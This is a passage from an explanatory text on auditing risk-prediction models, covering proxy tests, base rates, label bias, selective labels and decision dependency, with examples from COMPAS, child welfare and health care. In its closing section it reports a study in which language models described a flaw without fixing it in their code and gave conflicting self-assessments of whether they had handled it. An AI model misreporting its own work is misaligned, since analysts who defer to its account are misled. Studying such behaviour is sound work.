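The auditor first names one or more permissible proxies, which are recorded outcomes that reasonably stand for the goal. For the city, these could be evictions and emergency hospital visits. The auditor also names an impermissible proxy, which is something the model should not predict, such as race, gender, or the wrong construct. For example, a tool for diagnosing depression should not mainly detect chronic pain, because the two may need different treatment.

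Some ability to predict the impermissible proxy is acceptable, since it may be correlated with the real goal. The concern is a model that predicts it at least as well as the permissible ones. The test has three steps:

1. Recalibrate the score separately for each outcome. On records set aside for this purpose, the auditor fits a curve that converts the score into a probability of eviction, another that converts it into a probability of belonging to a given race, and so on. This method is called Platt scaling.
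2. Calculate each person's loss on each outcome. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so a probability of 0.8 costs 0.22 and a probability of 0.2 costs 1.61.
3. Test whether losses on the impermissible proxy are higher than losses on the permissible ones.

With one permissible proxy, the third step is a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The auditor subtracts each person's permissible loss from their impermissible loss, then ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs. The test statistic is the sum of the ranks of the positive differences minus the sum of the ranks of the negative ones. A large positive statistic means the model generally predicts the permissible outcome better.

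When there are several permissible proxies, the auditor ranks each person's losses from lowest (rank 1) to highest and averages the impermissible proxy's rank over everyone. With three permissible proxies, this average would be 2.5 if the model predicted all four outcomes equally well. The auditor then shuffles each person's losses among the outcomes many times. If few shuffles produce an average rank as high as the real one, the model passes.

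An auditor who tests several models or several impermissible proxies has more chances of a false pass. Holm's correction limits this risk by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and comparing each with a progressively looser threshold. With four tests and an overall error rate of 5%, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. Once a p-value misses its threshold, that test and all the remaining ones fail. Coston advises fixing the list of models in advance, because changing the model until one passes defeats the purpose of testing.

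A pass is stronger evidence than a fail because the test starts from the assumption that the model has the fault. A faulty model has at most a 5% chance of passing, so a pass is evidence against the fault. The test does not limit the chance that a sound model fails, which can easily happen with a small sample. Coston therefore calls a fail inconclusive and recommends collecting more data first. If the model still fails, the team should go back to the problem formulation. A model trained on a different target may pass, which would suggest that the task is sound and the first target was not.

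### Law-school admissions and COMPAS

Coston's first experiment uses data on US law students. A simple model uses only admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades will be above the median. The permissible proxies are first-year grades, cumulative grades and passing the bar exam. The impermissible proxies are gender and race (recorded only as white or non-white).

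The model's AUC was 0.63 for first-year grades, the outcome it was trained on, and 0.89 for race. In the rank test, race was the best-predicted of the four outcomes for 91% of people, and the model failed with a p-value near 1. For gender, the AUC was 0.50 and the model passed.

Coston also tried adversarial training on two models, one to hide race and the other to hide gender. In this method, a second model is trained to recover the attribute from the first model's internal representation, and the first is trained to prevent this. The model trained to hide gender passed the test for gender, but the one trained to hide race still failed the test for race. Without the recalibration step, both that model and the ordinary model would have passed the test for race.

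The second experiment tests the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The permissible proxy is re-arrest within two years, which Coston accepts only for illustration because arrest is a doubtful measure of crime. The impermissible proxies are being under 25 and being Black. Earlier research found that models of reoffending rely heavily on age and prior offences, so the scores might do little more than identify young defendants.

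The COMPAS scores had an AUC of 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. They failed the age test, with a p-value near 1, and narrowly failed the race test, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. But the paper's appendix lists the race test as a pass with a p-value near zero, so that result is best treated as unsettled. A model that Coston trained on the same data also failed the age test, which suggests that the age result is not specific to COMPAS. The data omit defendants who stayed in jail, so these results don't cover everyone a judge would have to assess.

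### The effect of base rates

Coston recalibrates the score for each outcome so that differences in base rates do not distort the comparison. Without recalibration, a model of above-median grades, which gives probabilities around 0.5, would look like a poor predictor of an outcome that is true of 93% of people, even if its score contained a lot of information about that outcome. Recalibration fixes this, but base rates still distort the comparison because a very common or very rare outcome has a low log loss even when the score contains no information about it.

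The arithmetic that follows is not Coston's, though it mostly uses the paper's figures. The best that an uninformative score can do is to give everyone the base rate *p*, for an average loss of:

−*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

Predicting the base rate for everyone gives a log loss of 0.69 for an outcome with a base rate of 50% and 0.25 for one with a base rate of 93%. Judged by log loss, an uninformative score would therefore seem to predict race (93%) much better than grades (50%).

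A model that gives every student the same probabilities would also roughly reproduce the 91% figure. About 93% of the students are white, so a model that gives everyone a 93% probability of being white has a loss of only 0.07 for each white student. Its loss on above-median grades is 0.69 for everyone. For students who passed the bar, its loss on bar passage is slightly higher than 0.07, provided that fewer students passed than were white, as the paper's figures imply. Race would then rank first for about 93% of students and last for the other 7%. In the real model, race ranked first for 91% and last for 5%.

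In a clearer case from the paper's appendix, Coston tested the same model with high family income, which applies to about 8% of applicants, as the impermissible proxy. The model could barely predict high income, with an AUC of 0.54 against 0.65 for cumulative grades. Yet it had a lower loss on income than on grades for 92% of applicants, and it failed the test. Because 92% is also the share of applicants without a high income, a model that gave every applicant an 8% probability of high income would have produced the same figure.

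The table compares the average gap in log loss that Coston reports for each single-proxy test with the gap an uninformative score would produce. A positive gap means the impermissible outcome had the lower loss.

| Comparison | AUC, permissible | AUC, impermissible | Reported gap | Gap with no information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school: grades and race | 0.63 | 0.89 | +0.50 | +0.44 to +0.47 |
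| Law school: grades and gender | 0.63 | 0.50 | −0.03 | about +0.01 |
| COMPAS: re-arrest and age under 25 | 0.70 | 0.69 | +0.14 | about +0.17 |
| COMPAS: re-arrest and race | 0.70 | 0.68 | −0.03 | about 0 |

The first row gives a range because the paper reports the share of white students as 93% in one place and 94% in another. The COMPAS rows use an assumed re-arrest rate of 45%, the usual figure for this dataset. With that rate, Coston's PPV and error figures imply that about 21% of defendants were under 25 and 51% were Black.

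Base rates explain roughly nine-tenths of the gap for race in the law-school data. The remaining gap is in the same direction, and the AUC of 0.89 leaves little doubt that the model contains far more information about race than about grades. Coston's conclusion therefore holds, but the 91% figure adds almost no support for it. The adversarial model's AUC for race, however, was only 0.64, between its AUCs for first-year grades (0.60) and bar passage (0.65), so adversarial training removed most of the information about race even though the test result did not change.

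For COMPAS and age, base rates account for the whole gap. Adjusted for base rates, the scores predict re-arrest slightly better than they predict youth, in line with the AUCs. A near-tie is still a reason for concern, but the p-value near 1 greatly overstates the evidence, because an uninformative score would have failed in the same way.

The distortion can also produce a false pass. Suppose 57% of people are women, half of all people have above-median grades, and the score is uninformative about both gender and grades. The loss on gender is then 0.13 lower than the loss on grades for every woman and 0.15 higher for every man. The men's differences are larger in size, so they get all the highest ranks, and with a few thousand people the uninformative score passes the signed-rank test. A pass is good evidence only if the model also predicts the permissible outcome reasonably well.

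A comparison with a no-information baseline would correct most of this. For each outcome, the auditor calculates how much lower the loss is with the score than with the base rate alone, then divides the difference by the base-rate loss. The division is needed because a baseline loss of 0.25 leaves less room for improvement than one of 0.69. AUC is simpler and does not depend on the base rate. The auditor can resample the records many times and report an interval for the difference in AUC, which addresses Coston's objection that people who compare AUCs by eye ignore sampling error. But AUC averages over thresholds that nobody will use, so the auditor should also look at the flagged group.

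### Assuming some of the labels are wrong

Even a corrected version of Coston's test compares recorded outcomes only with one another, so it does not show how much a model's results would change if some labels were wrong. An auditor can examine this with a sensitivity analysis, by assuming a certain amount of label error and calculating the range of results compatible with it.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derived simple formulas for the case where the records miss some true positives but contain no false positives. In the city example, the model flagged 1,350 families, including 400 of the 500 with an opened case, so its PPV was about 30% and it missed 20% of the recorded positives. Suppose another 200 families were in need but never had a case opened.

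If the model flagged all 200 of them, its true PPV is 600 out of 1,350, or 44%, and it missed 100 of the 700 families in need, or 14%. If it flagged none of them, its PPV stays at 30% and it missed 300 of the 700, or 43%. The council cannot tell from the records where in these ranges the true values fall. If it requires the model to miss no more than a quarter of the families in need, the recorded miss rate of 20% is not enough to show that the model meets that requirement.

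Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to a dispute about COMPAS. Among defendants with no recorded re-arrest, the tool labels Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants, and some researchers attributed this to the groups' different re-arrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues assumed that 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, enough to make the two groups' true reoffense rates equal. For simplicity, they treated the records of Black defendants as complete. The disparities grew instead of disappearing under most ways of dividing the hidden reoffenders between high and low scores.

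*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) extended this to other kinds of error. The auditor draws a causal graph of how the recorded data differ from the intended data, chooses a parameter for the amount of error, such as the probability that the proxy differs from the true outcome, and adds any further assumptions. Software then searches for the highest and lowest values of the fairness measure that fit the data. The researchers applied this method to 14 standard datasets. Comparisons of how often a model flags each group were the least sensitive to error, because they do not use the outcome, while comparisons of predictive value between groups were the most sensitive. On one census dataset, with up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing, the worst-case gap in error rates reached the largest value possible.

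These are worst cases, and extra assumptions can narrow them. Fawkes and colleagues show that if hidden positives have the same distribution of scores as recorded ones, the true share of missed positives equals the recorded share, however many are hidden. Under that assumption, the city's true share would be 20%. But families who hide their trouble probably leave fewer traces in the records and get lower scores, so the true share is likely to be nearer 43%. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions create a false sense of security, and recommend first running the analysis with as few assumptions as possible.

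Researchers can observe the effect by deliberately corrupting good labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes such an experiment with models that outline regions of an image. When the researchers raised corruption from 50% to 75% on a dataset of faces, the model would have seemed fairer to a team relying on the corrupted labels, because the measured gap in accuracy between groups shrank from 11.4% to 10.0%. Measured against the clean labels, the gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

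### When more inputs make a model worse

Developers often give a model every available input, expecting it to ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that when the label is a biased proxy for the real outcome, an extra input can make predictions of that outcome worse, even though it nearly always improves predictions of the proxy.

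For example, suppose two defendants each have three past arrests. Police catch half of all offences in the first defendant's neighbourhood and a quarter in the second's, so the first has probably committed about six offences and the second about twelve. Suppose also that people in both neighbourhoods average eight offences over the same period, and that each person's next total falls halfway between their past total and that average. The first defendant will then commit seven new offences and the second ten, but the first can expect 3.5 new arrests and the second 2.5. A model that uses the neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first defendant, and a judge who reads the score as a measure of crime will detain the first defendant even though the second will commit more offences. A model that uses only past arrests would rate the two equally, which is closer to the truth.

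The general result concerns a true outcome *Y*, a proxy *Y′*, the existing inputs *X* and an extra input *Z*. Adding *Z* to a model that predicts *Y′* as well as possible changes its mean squared error on *Y* by:

E[Var(*Y′* | *X*)] − E[Var(*Y′* | *X*, *Z*)] − 2 E[Cov(*Ŷ*, *Y* | *X*)]

Here *Ŷ* is the prediction of the larger model. The first two terms together measure how much *Z* helps to predict the proxy, and their combined value is never negative. The last term measures whether the resulting changes in the predictions follow the true outcome. Adding *Z* therefore reduces the error only if the changes follow the true outcome closely enough to outweigh the first two terms.

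A simpler rule applies when *Z* is a single input that enters the prediction linearly. The team should leave *Z* out if, among people with the same *X*, it is correlated with the proxy but is either uncorrelated with the true outcome or correlated with it in the opposite direction. More inputs do help if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the inputs.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on health-cost data from Obermeyer and colleagues, who had released a synthetic version to protect patients' privacy. They trained one model to predict cost from all 150 inputs and another to predict it from 128, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. Choosing a better target is a more direct remedy, but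 a team that has no better target can still remove inputs.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) measured fairness and found that biased labels did the most harm in datasets whose inputs strongly revealed which group a person belonged to. Removing those inputs could reduce the harm.

The rule is hard to apply because one of its two correlations involves the true outcome, which the team usually cannot see. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 felony arrests in a US county, they had to simulate the offences. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped if, among people of the same age and arrest record, those from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend, but hurt if they were more likely to by a large enough margin. Teams can run similar simulations over a range of plausible assumptions, or measure the true outcome for a small sample.

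In the city, the district office is the obvious input to examine, because one office logs every phone call as a case. Among otherwise similar families, living in that office's district raises the chance of an opened case but may have nothing to do with need. Keeping the district in the model would improve its score on a held-out test, because the district helps predict case openings. A household survey with enough families from each district could show whether families in that district need more help.

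## Whether the outcome was recorded for everyone the model will judge

With a household survey, the city could find out which families need help now, but not how the families that caseworkers have already helped would have fared without that help. Past decisions to help, detain or refuse people kept some outcomes out of the records and changed others. A held-out test detects neither problem because its data come from the same records.

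### Missing outcomes and changed outcomes

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, more than 60% of the US population lives in places where a risk-assessment tool informs that decision. Arrest records may show that a released defendant committed a new offence, but they cannot show what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call such data selective labels, meaning outcomes recorded only for people who received a certain past decision. Similarly, lenders observe defaults only on loans they approved. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) traces the problem to evaluation data that come from the same decision system people want to improve.

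A team that trains and tests a model only on released defendants doesn't learn how well it works on detained defendants, who may differ from those released. Coston and colleagues cite two cases in which such a difference mattered. In consumer lending, a model's performance gaps between demographic groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. In data on New York's stop-and-frisk policing, error rates that were equal among the people police had stopped were significantly unequal among all residents.

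In other projects an outcome is recorded for everyone, but the past decision influenced it. This problem is called decision dependency. For example, a child-welfare hotline can record whether a new report about a child arrives within six months, whether or not the agency investigated the first one. But an investigation may lead to counselling or home visits that make a new report less likely. The table compares the recorded outcome with what the decision-maker needs to know in several settings.

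| Decision | Recorded outcome | Who has one | What the decision-maker needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | Re-arrest | Released defendants | What the defendant would do if released |
| Loan approval | Default | Borrowers | Whether the applicant would default if given the loan |
| Child-welfare investigation | Removal from home | Investigated families | The danger to the child if nobody investigates |
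| Child-welfare investigation | New report within six months | All families, though investigation may change it | The danger to the child if nobody investigates |
| Care-management enrolment | Medical cost | All patients, though enrolment may change it | The patient's need without the programme |

Removal from home, the outcome that the Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts, is the most troublesome case. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, point out that removal is observed only for families under investigation, so it cannot be used to estimate the risk if a family is not investigated. Collecting more records of removals would not help, because they too would come only from investigated families.

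### How effective help can make people look safe

Suppose 1,000 families have similar files. In the past, the agency investigated and helped 600 of them, and 60 of those (10%) had a new report within six months. It took no action on the other 400, and 160 of those (40%) had a new report. The records show 220 new reports, a rate of 22%. If the families were alike apart from the agency's decision, their risk without help was 40%.

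Now suppose the agency never investigated families with a different kind of file, and 30% of them had a new report. A model trained on all the records will rank this second group above the first. Caseworkers will then visit families with a 30% risk before families with a 40% risk, because help worked so well for the 40% group.

Let *X* be the facts recorded about a family before the decision, *T* the decision (1 if the agency acted and 0 if it did not), and *Y* the recorded outcome. E[*Y* | *X*] is the average recorded outcome among families with the facts *X*, which is 22% in the first group. *Y*(0) is the outcome without intervention, and E[*Y*(0) | *X*] is its average, here 40%. E[*Y* | *X*] depends on the agency's decisions as well as on the families. If the agency had investigated 800 of the same 1,000 families with the same success rate, the recorded rate would have been 16%.

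Testing on held-out records favours the wrong model. A model that gives the first group a 22% risk is perfectly calibrated on those records, while one that gives the correct 40% seems to overestimate risk by 18 percentage points.

Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a case in which researchers had trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. In the data, patients with a history of asthma had a lower death rate than other patients, because doctors considered asthma so dangerous in combination with pneumonia that they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital had sent asthma patients home because of their low risk scores, it would have withheld the care that had kept their death rate low.

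The researchers noticed the fault because one of their models consisted of rules that a person could read. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but nobody could easily see what it had learned. An auditor can therefore fit a simple, readable model first and ask a clinician whether any factor that appears to lower risk actually raises it. This only catches errors that look absurd to an expert, and a 22% risk for the families in the example would not surprise anyone.

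### Estimating the outcome without intervention

Nobody can observe *Y*(0) for a family the agency helped, but a team can estimate its average if two assumptions hold.

The first is that no unrecorded factor influenced both the agency's past decisions and the outcome. Among families with the same recorded facts, those the agency investigated must have had the same risk without help as those it left alone. Statisticians call this conditional ignorability. The second is that the agency left alone some families of every kind for which the model will make predictions, so that the model can learn from their outcomes. This is called overlap, and it requires P(*T* = 0 | *X*) > 0.

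The estimate then follows in two steps:

E[*Y*(0) | *X*] = E[*Y*(0) | *X*, *T* = 0] = E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0]

The first equality holds because, without unrecorded reasons, the untreated families with facts *X* have the same average *Y*(0) as all families with those facts. The second holds because an untreated family's recorded outcome is its outcome without intervention, provided that investigating one family does not change another's outcome. Overlap ensures that the last expression can be calculated. The team therefore trains the model only on untreated cases and applies it to everyone. In the example, the model learns the 40% rate from the 400 families the agency left alone.

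This estimates a family's risk but not how much the family would benefit from help, which would also require its outcome with help. The same reasoning applies to approved applicants in lending, where the useful prediction is what happens if the applicant gets the loan.

The assumption about unrecorded reasons is the weaker of the two. Suppose call workers tended to investigate when the caller sounded frightened, and nobody recorded the caller's tone. The 600 investigated families might then have had a 60% risk without help, which would make the whole group's risk 52% instead of 40%. If the call workers had instead chosen families that were easy to reach and in less danger, with a 20% risk without help, the whole group's risk would be 28%, and the group would rank below the second one. The two groups switch order if the investigated families' risk without help is below about 23%. An auditor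 can ask experienced call workers whether a risk that low is plausible.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues call this assumption untestable but consider it reasonable for Allegheny County, where the records capture most of what call workers use. Those records include the workers' own ratings of risk and danger, which presumably reflect some of what they heard on the phone. The assumption would be much less reasonable for a county that stores only the type of allegation and the child's age.

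### Checks on the records before training

The auditor can begin with a table that shows, for each kind of case, how many people received each past decision and what outcomes were recorded for them. This reveals missing outcomes, including some that were recorded as if someone had observed them. For example, a court system may store "no re-arrest" for a defendant who spent the whole period in jail, and a model will treat that as good behaviour.

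The table is harder to interpret when everyone has an outcome. A large difference in outcome rates between investigated and uninvestigated families may come from the help or from the way call workers chose whom to investigate. Similar rates do not rule out a problem, because call workers may have picked families at higher risk and the help may have lowered that risk to the level of the others. In either case, the auditor should ask the staff what happens after each decision and whether it could affect the outcome.

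The same table shows which groups always or nearly always received the intervention. If the agency investigated every family with a past removal, the data contain no outcomes for such families without an investigation. A model trained on untreated cases will still score these families, but only by extrapolating from other families. If the agency left one in a hundred uninvestigated, that one family's outcome has to represent all hundred.

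Coston, Mishler and colleagues suggest filtering out cases in which the decision is nearly certain, since nobody needs a risk score to make it. This is sensible if the specification also forbids using the model on such cases, but it does not help an agency reconsider how it handles them. For example, if a hospital had sent every asthma patient to intensive care, its doctors could not learn from its records which of them would be safe at home.

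### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

When some decision-makers are stricter than others, the lenient ones' decisions provide outcomes for some of the cases that the strict ones would have refused. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used this to evaluate predictions under selective labels. The method works best where cases are assigned to decision-makers more or less at random, as in some courts, because each judge then sees similar defendants. Guerdan and colleagues list the method's main assumption as varied acceptance rates, which here means that some judges must release more people than others.

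Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 reoffend. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 112 reoffend. To compare a model with the strict judge, the auditor takes the lenient judge's 900 released defendants and removes the 200 to whom the model gives the highest risk scores. That leaves 700 people, all with recorded outcomes. If fewer than 112 reoffended, the model would have done better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

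The comparison also partly tests the assumption about unrecorded reasons. If judges used only what is in the file, released defendants with identical files should reoffend at the same rate whichever judge released them. If those released by the strict judge reoffend less often, that judge was probably acting on something missing from the file. The test fails if the judges also affect reoffending in other ways, such as by imposing different supervision.

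Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied whether an algorithm could improve on judges' bail decisions, even though crime outcomes exist only for released defendants. According to Technotrends' newsletter summary of the study, *Reducing Crime with AI*, the jail population could fall by 40% without an increase in the crime rate, and the disproportionate jailing of African-Americans and Hispanics could also fall. In an earlier version of the paper, Kleinberg and colleagues reported similar results for a national dataset and concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were a signal. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News.

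These results suggest that selective labels need not rule out a bail model. But the 40% figure is estimated from past cases rather than observed in courts that followed the algorithm, and judges may weigh things that the model does not predict, such as the severity of a possible crime. Even with more data, the method could not show what the 100 defendants in the example whom even the lenient judge detained would have done if released. An agency cannot use the method if one official decides every case or if all its officials follow the same rule.

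### Worst-case bounds

An auditor who cannot defend any assumption about the missing outcomes can still calculate the range in which the true reoffending rate must lie. Suppose judges released 70% of defendants and 20% of those released reoffended, which is 14% of all defendants. The rate for everyone is then 14% if none of the detained defendants would have reoffended if released, and 44% (14% plus the 30% who were detained) if all of them would have.

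If a share *r* of people have a recorded outcome and the rate among them is *q*, the rate for everyone lies between *rq* and *rq* + (1 − *r*). The width of this range is 1 − *r*, the share of people without a recorded outcome. If a court has no recorded outcome for 30% of people, the range is 30 percentage points wide, even with a million records.

Comparing decision-makers who differ in strictness can narrow the range. In the example with two judges, the reoffending rate could be anywhere from 11% to 41% based on the strict judge's records alone, but only from 18% to 28% based on the lenient judge's. If the two judges saw similar defendants, the narrower range applies to both caseloads.

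For decision dependency, the auditor treats the outcomes of people who received the intervention as missing, because those outcomes do not show what would have happened without it. Of the 1,000 families, 400 were not investigated, and 160 of those had a new report, so the risk without help lies between 16% and 76%. This range includes the second group's 30%, so without further assumptions the auditor cannot tell from the records which group is at greater risk.

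One modest assumption is that the families staff investigated were at least as much at risk as similar families they left alone. If experienced staff are confident of this, the lower bound rises from 16% to 40%, which places the first group above the second. The same assumption would narrow the bail range from 14%–44% to 20%–44%. Coston and colleagues also mention sensitivity models, which can be used when the data omit some of the reasons for past decisions. These models produce bounds by limiting how strongly the missing reasons could have affected the result.

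Bounds tend to be widest where the model matters most, because past decision-makers usually intervened with the people it would flag. Suppose the model flags 100 defendants. Judges detained 60 of them and released the other 40, and 20 of those released reoffended. The PPV for reoffending if released is then between 20%, if none of the detained defendants would have reoffended, and 80%, if all of them would have.

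Whether that range is too wide depends on the performance requirement. If the court requires a PPV of at least 15%, the model meets it even in the worst case. If it requires 90%, the model fails even in the best case. A requirement of 50% falls inside the range, so the team cannot tell from these records whether the model meets it. The team then needs either an assumption that people who know the work would defend, or new outcomes, perhaps from releasing a random sample of borderline defendants. Many agencies could not do the equivalent safely or lawfully. If neither option is available, the specification has to change, because nobody can demonstrate the required performance from the data, whichever algorithm they use.

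### What happened when researchers corrected a child-welfare model

Coston, Mishler and colleagues tested how much decision dependency matters using more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline. Each record contained over 1,000 facts about the call and the people involved. The target, a new report within six months, can be observed whether or not the agency investigated. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* reports estimates from this dataset that put the recorded rate of new reports at 25%, the rate with no investigations at 30%, and the rate with everyone investigated at 20%.

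The researchers trained one model on all the calls and another only on calls that the agency had not investigated. The model trained on all calls looked better when compared against the recorded outcomes, but the two looked about equal on uninvestigated calls alone. In a third evaluation, which estimated *Y*(0) for every call, the model trained on uninvestigated calls looked better. The model trained on all calls underestimated risk for both Black and white families.

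The third method, called doubly robust estimation, uses a model *ŝ*₀(*X*) of the risk without investigation and a model *π̂*(*X*) of the chance that the agency investigates. It assigns each case the value:

*ŝ*₀(*X*) + [(1 − *T*) / (1 − *π̂*(*X*))] × (*Y* − *ŝ*₀(*X*))

An investigated case gets its predicted risk. An uninvestigated case gets its predicted risk plus a correction for the prediction's error, which is given extra weight because the case also represents similar cases that the agency investigated. Suppose the risk model wrongly predicts 30% for all 1,000 families in the earlier example. The 600 investigated families each get 0.30. The agency left 40% of the group uninvestigated, so each uninvestigated family's error is multiplied by 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. The 160 with a new report each get 0.30 + 2.5 × 0.70 = 2.05, and the 240 without one each get 0.30 − 2.5 × 0.30 = −0.45. The average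 across all 1,000 families is 40%, the correct answer. The method works if either of its two models is right, but it still assumes that the agency had no unrecorded reasons for choosing which families to investigate.

Because the true *Y*(0) was unavailable, the researchers also compared the scores with social workers' later decisions. They expected the highest risk among children whom the agency placed outside the home, followed by families offered services, other investigated families, and finally uninvestigated families. The model trained on uninvestigated calls followed this order. The model trained on all calls rated more of the uninvestigated families as high-risk than of any other group.

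The agency was investigating about half of all calls. At that rate, the model trained on all calls would have screened out nearly half of the children who were later placed outside the home, while the other model would have screened out 27%. The model trained on all calls predicted placement slightly worse than random guessing, with an AUC of 0.48, compared with 0.62 for the other model.

This is strong evidence that the ordinary model underestimated risk for families whom the agency had helped, but weaker evidence that the corrected model identifies children in danger. An AUC of 0.62 is modest, and placement depends on the agency's own judgment. New reports are also a doubtful proxy for harm, since Coston and colleagues expect them to be more common for poor families and families of colour than for other families with the same true risk.

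Decision dependency can also distort a fairness audit. Coston, Mishler and colleagues give the example of a model that perfectly predicts which pupils will fail an exam without a tutor. Every pupil with a tutor passes, but tutoring clashes with the girls' sports practice, so only boys receive it. Some boys whom the model correctly flagged pass and appear in the records as false positives. An auditor who relies on those records would conclude that the model is unfair to boys. In the paper's experiments, an existing method for reducing disparities in recorded outcomes sometimes increased the disparity measured against the outcomes that would have occurred without intervention.

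### Five faults in one causal map

The Allegheny study corrected for the agency's past decisions but still had a questionable proxy. Guerdan and colleagues provide a way to keep track of such combinations. Their causal diagram has one point each for the recorded facts, the unrecorded information that people use, the past decision, the outcome people care about and the proxy in the data. Arrows show which of these affect which others. An auditor can draw it for a project on one page, and each fault corresponds to a particular arrow or group of arrows:

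- Outcome measurement error occurs when the proxy differs systematically from the outcome people care about.
- Intervention effects occur when the past decision changed the outcome, as in the example of the 1,000 families.
- Selective labels occur when the outcome exists only after one of the possible decisions.
- Selection bias occurs when recorded or unrecorded facts influenced the decision, so that some groups are over- or under-represented among the outcomes.
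- Confounding occurs when unrecorded information influenced both the decision and the outcome, so that ordinary causal methods cannot fully correct for the decision.

The most important causal link is from the decision to the outcome. Without it, the only remaining problem is measurement error. For example, a person's guess about the calories in a photographed meal doesn't change the calories. Many laboratory studies of how people work with algorithms use tasks like this, and their results may not carry over to bail or child welfare, where decisions affect outcomes. In the calorie task, people who know something the model doesn't can use it to correct the model. In child welfare, the same kind of knowledge may have influenced past decisions, which would then bias the training data.

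Correcting one fault can leave others in place. If a health system trained its care-management model only on patients outside the programme, it would account for the programme's effect on cost, but cost would still understate the needs of Black patients. Guerdan and colleagues recommend looking for remaining faults with the "oracle test", a thought experiment proposed by Chouldechova and colleagues. The auditor imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what concerns remain. For the 1,000 families, such a model would correctly predict all 220 recorded reports, but the agency would still not know who would be in danger without its help.

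### When a language model writes the analysis

Agencies can now have a language model code the whole analysis, including the choice of training records. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Jennifer Zhang and Amanda Coston tested whether code written by such models accounts for decision dependency. They chose this fault because it has a concrete remedy visible in code. The code passed if it trained only on untreated cases, gave treated cases zero weight and reweighted the rest, or included the decision as an input and set it to "no intervention" when making predictions.

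The study tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six older and five newer. The tasks were to predict new reports in child welfare, medical costs in health care, and earnings in a job-training programme. Each request described the data, listed the columns, gave ten sample rows and asked for Python code. Seven versions of the prompt ranged from no guidance to full instructions. The child-welfare data had two versions, making four datasets in all. Each model received 30 requests for each combination of prompt and dataset, for a total of 9,240 responses. The table shows the share of responses for the simpler child-welfare dataset whose code estimated the outcome without intervention.

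| Guidance in the prompt | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of the setting | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of the setting | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

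Among the newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 chose a suitable procedure without guidance in 24 of 30 child-welfare responses, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on employment because the job-training data are famous in causal inference research. If so, the 78% figure may be a poor estimate of how well the models would do on an agency's own unpublished records.

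The near-perfect results with a plain description also need careful interpretation, because that description said outcomes might differ between investigated and uninvestigated cases since investigation "may have protective effects". An analyst who writes this has already noticed the problem. The results show that the newer models reliably act on such a hint, but an analyst who has overlooked decision dependency is more likely to write something like the prompt without guidance. However, that prompt was for a model of new reports, so code that predicts recorded reports does follow it literally.

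Many responses described the problem but did not address it in the code. Without guidance, this happened in 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses, 40% of their health-care responses and 14% of their employment responses. GPT-6 Astra, for example, explained the problem in 28 of its 30 child-welfare responses and addressed it in none. Of the 86 child-welfare responses that described the problem without addressing it, 63 warned that the code did not estimate outcomes without intervention. Such a warning is useful only if somebody reads it and changes the code, and analysts often defer to an AI assistant's choices.

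The study is limited because Zhang and Coston did not run the code and used a language model for most of the scoring, although its judgements of the code matched a human reader's in 104 of 105 responses in the main check on newer models. The practical effect of the error also varies between settings. The agency investigated about half the cases in the child-welfare data, but only 0.9% of patients in the health-care data were enrolled in the programme. Leaving those patients in the training data would barely change the average, though it could distort predictions for the sickest patients if the programme chose mostly from that group.

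Code can be correct even if its assumptions don't hold. When the prompt told the models to train on untreated cases, nearly all did, but only 21% of the newer models' suitable responses named an assumption that this procedure requires, compared with 2% for the older models. An auditor should therefore find the line of code that selects the training records, then ask the analyst why past decision-makers left those people untreated.

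Asking the language model whether it has dealt with the problem is less reliable. In a follow-up with the older models, Zhang and Coston asked about the same code in two ways, one requesting a percentage and the other offering a list of categories. The answers conflicted in 331 of 1,260 cases. In these, the model answered "N/A" to the percentage question, meaning that its approach did not attempt to avoid the distortion, but chose a level of confidence from the list.

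## Whether the outcome can be predicted well enough

A target may be too hard to predict even if it represents the real goal and the records contain it for everyone. Poor accuracy ended the CarCorp project, for example. An estimate of the best performance any model could reach would have helped the team, especially before they spent months on training.

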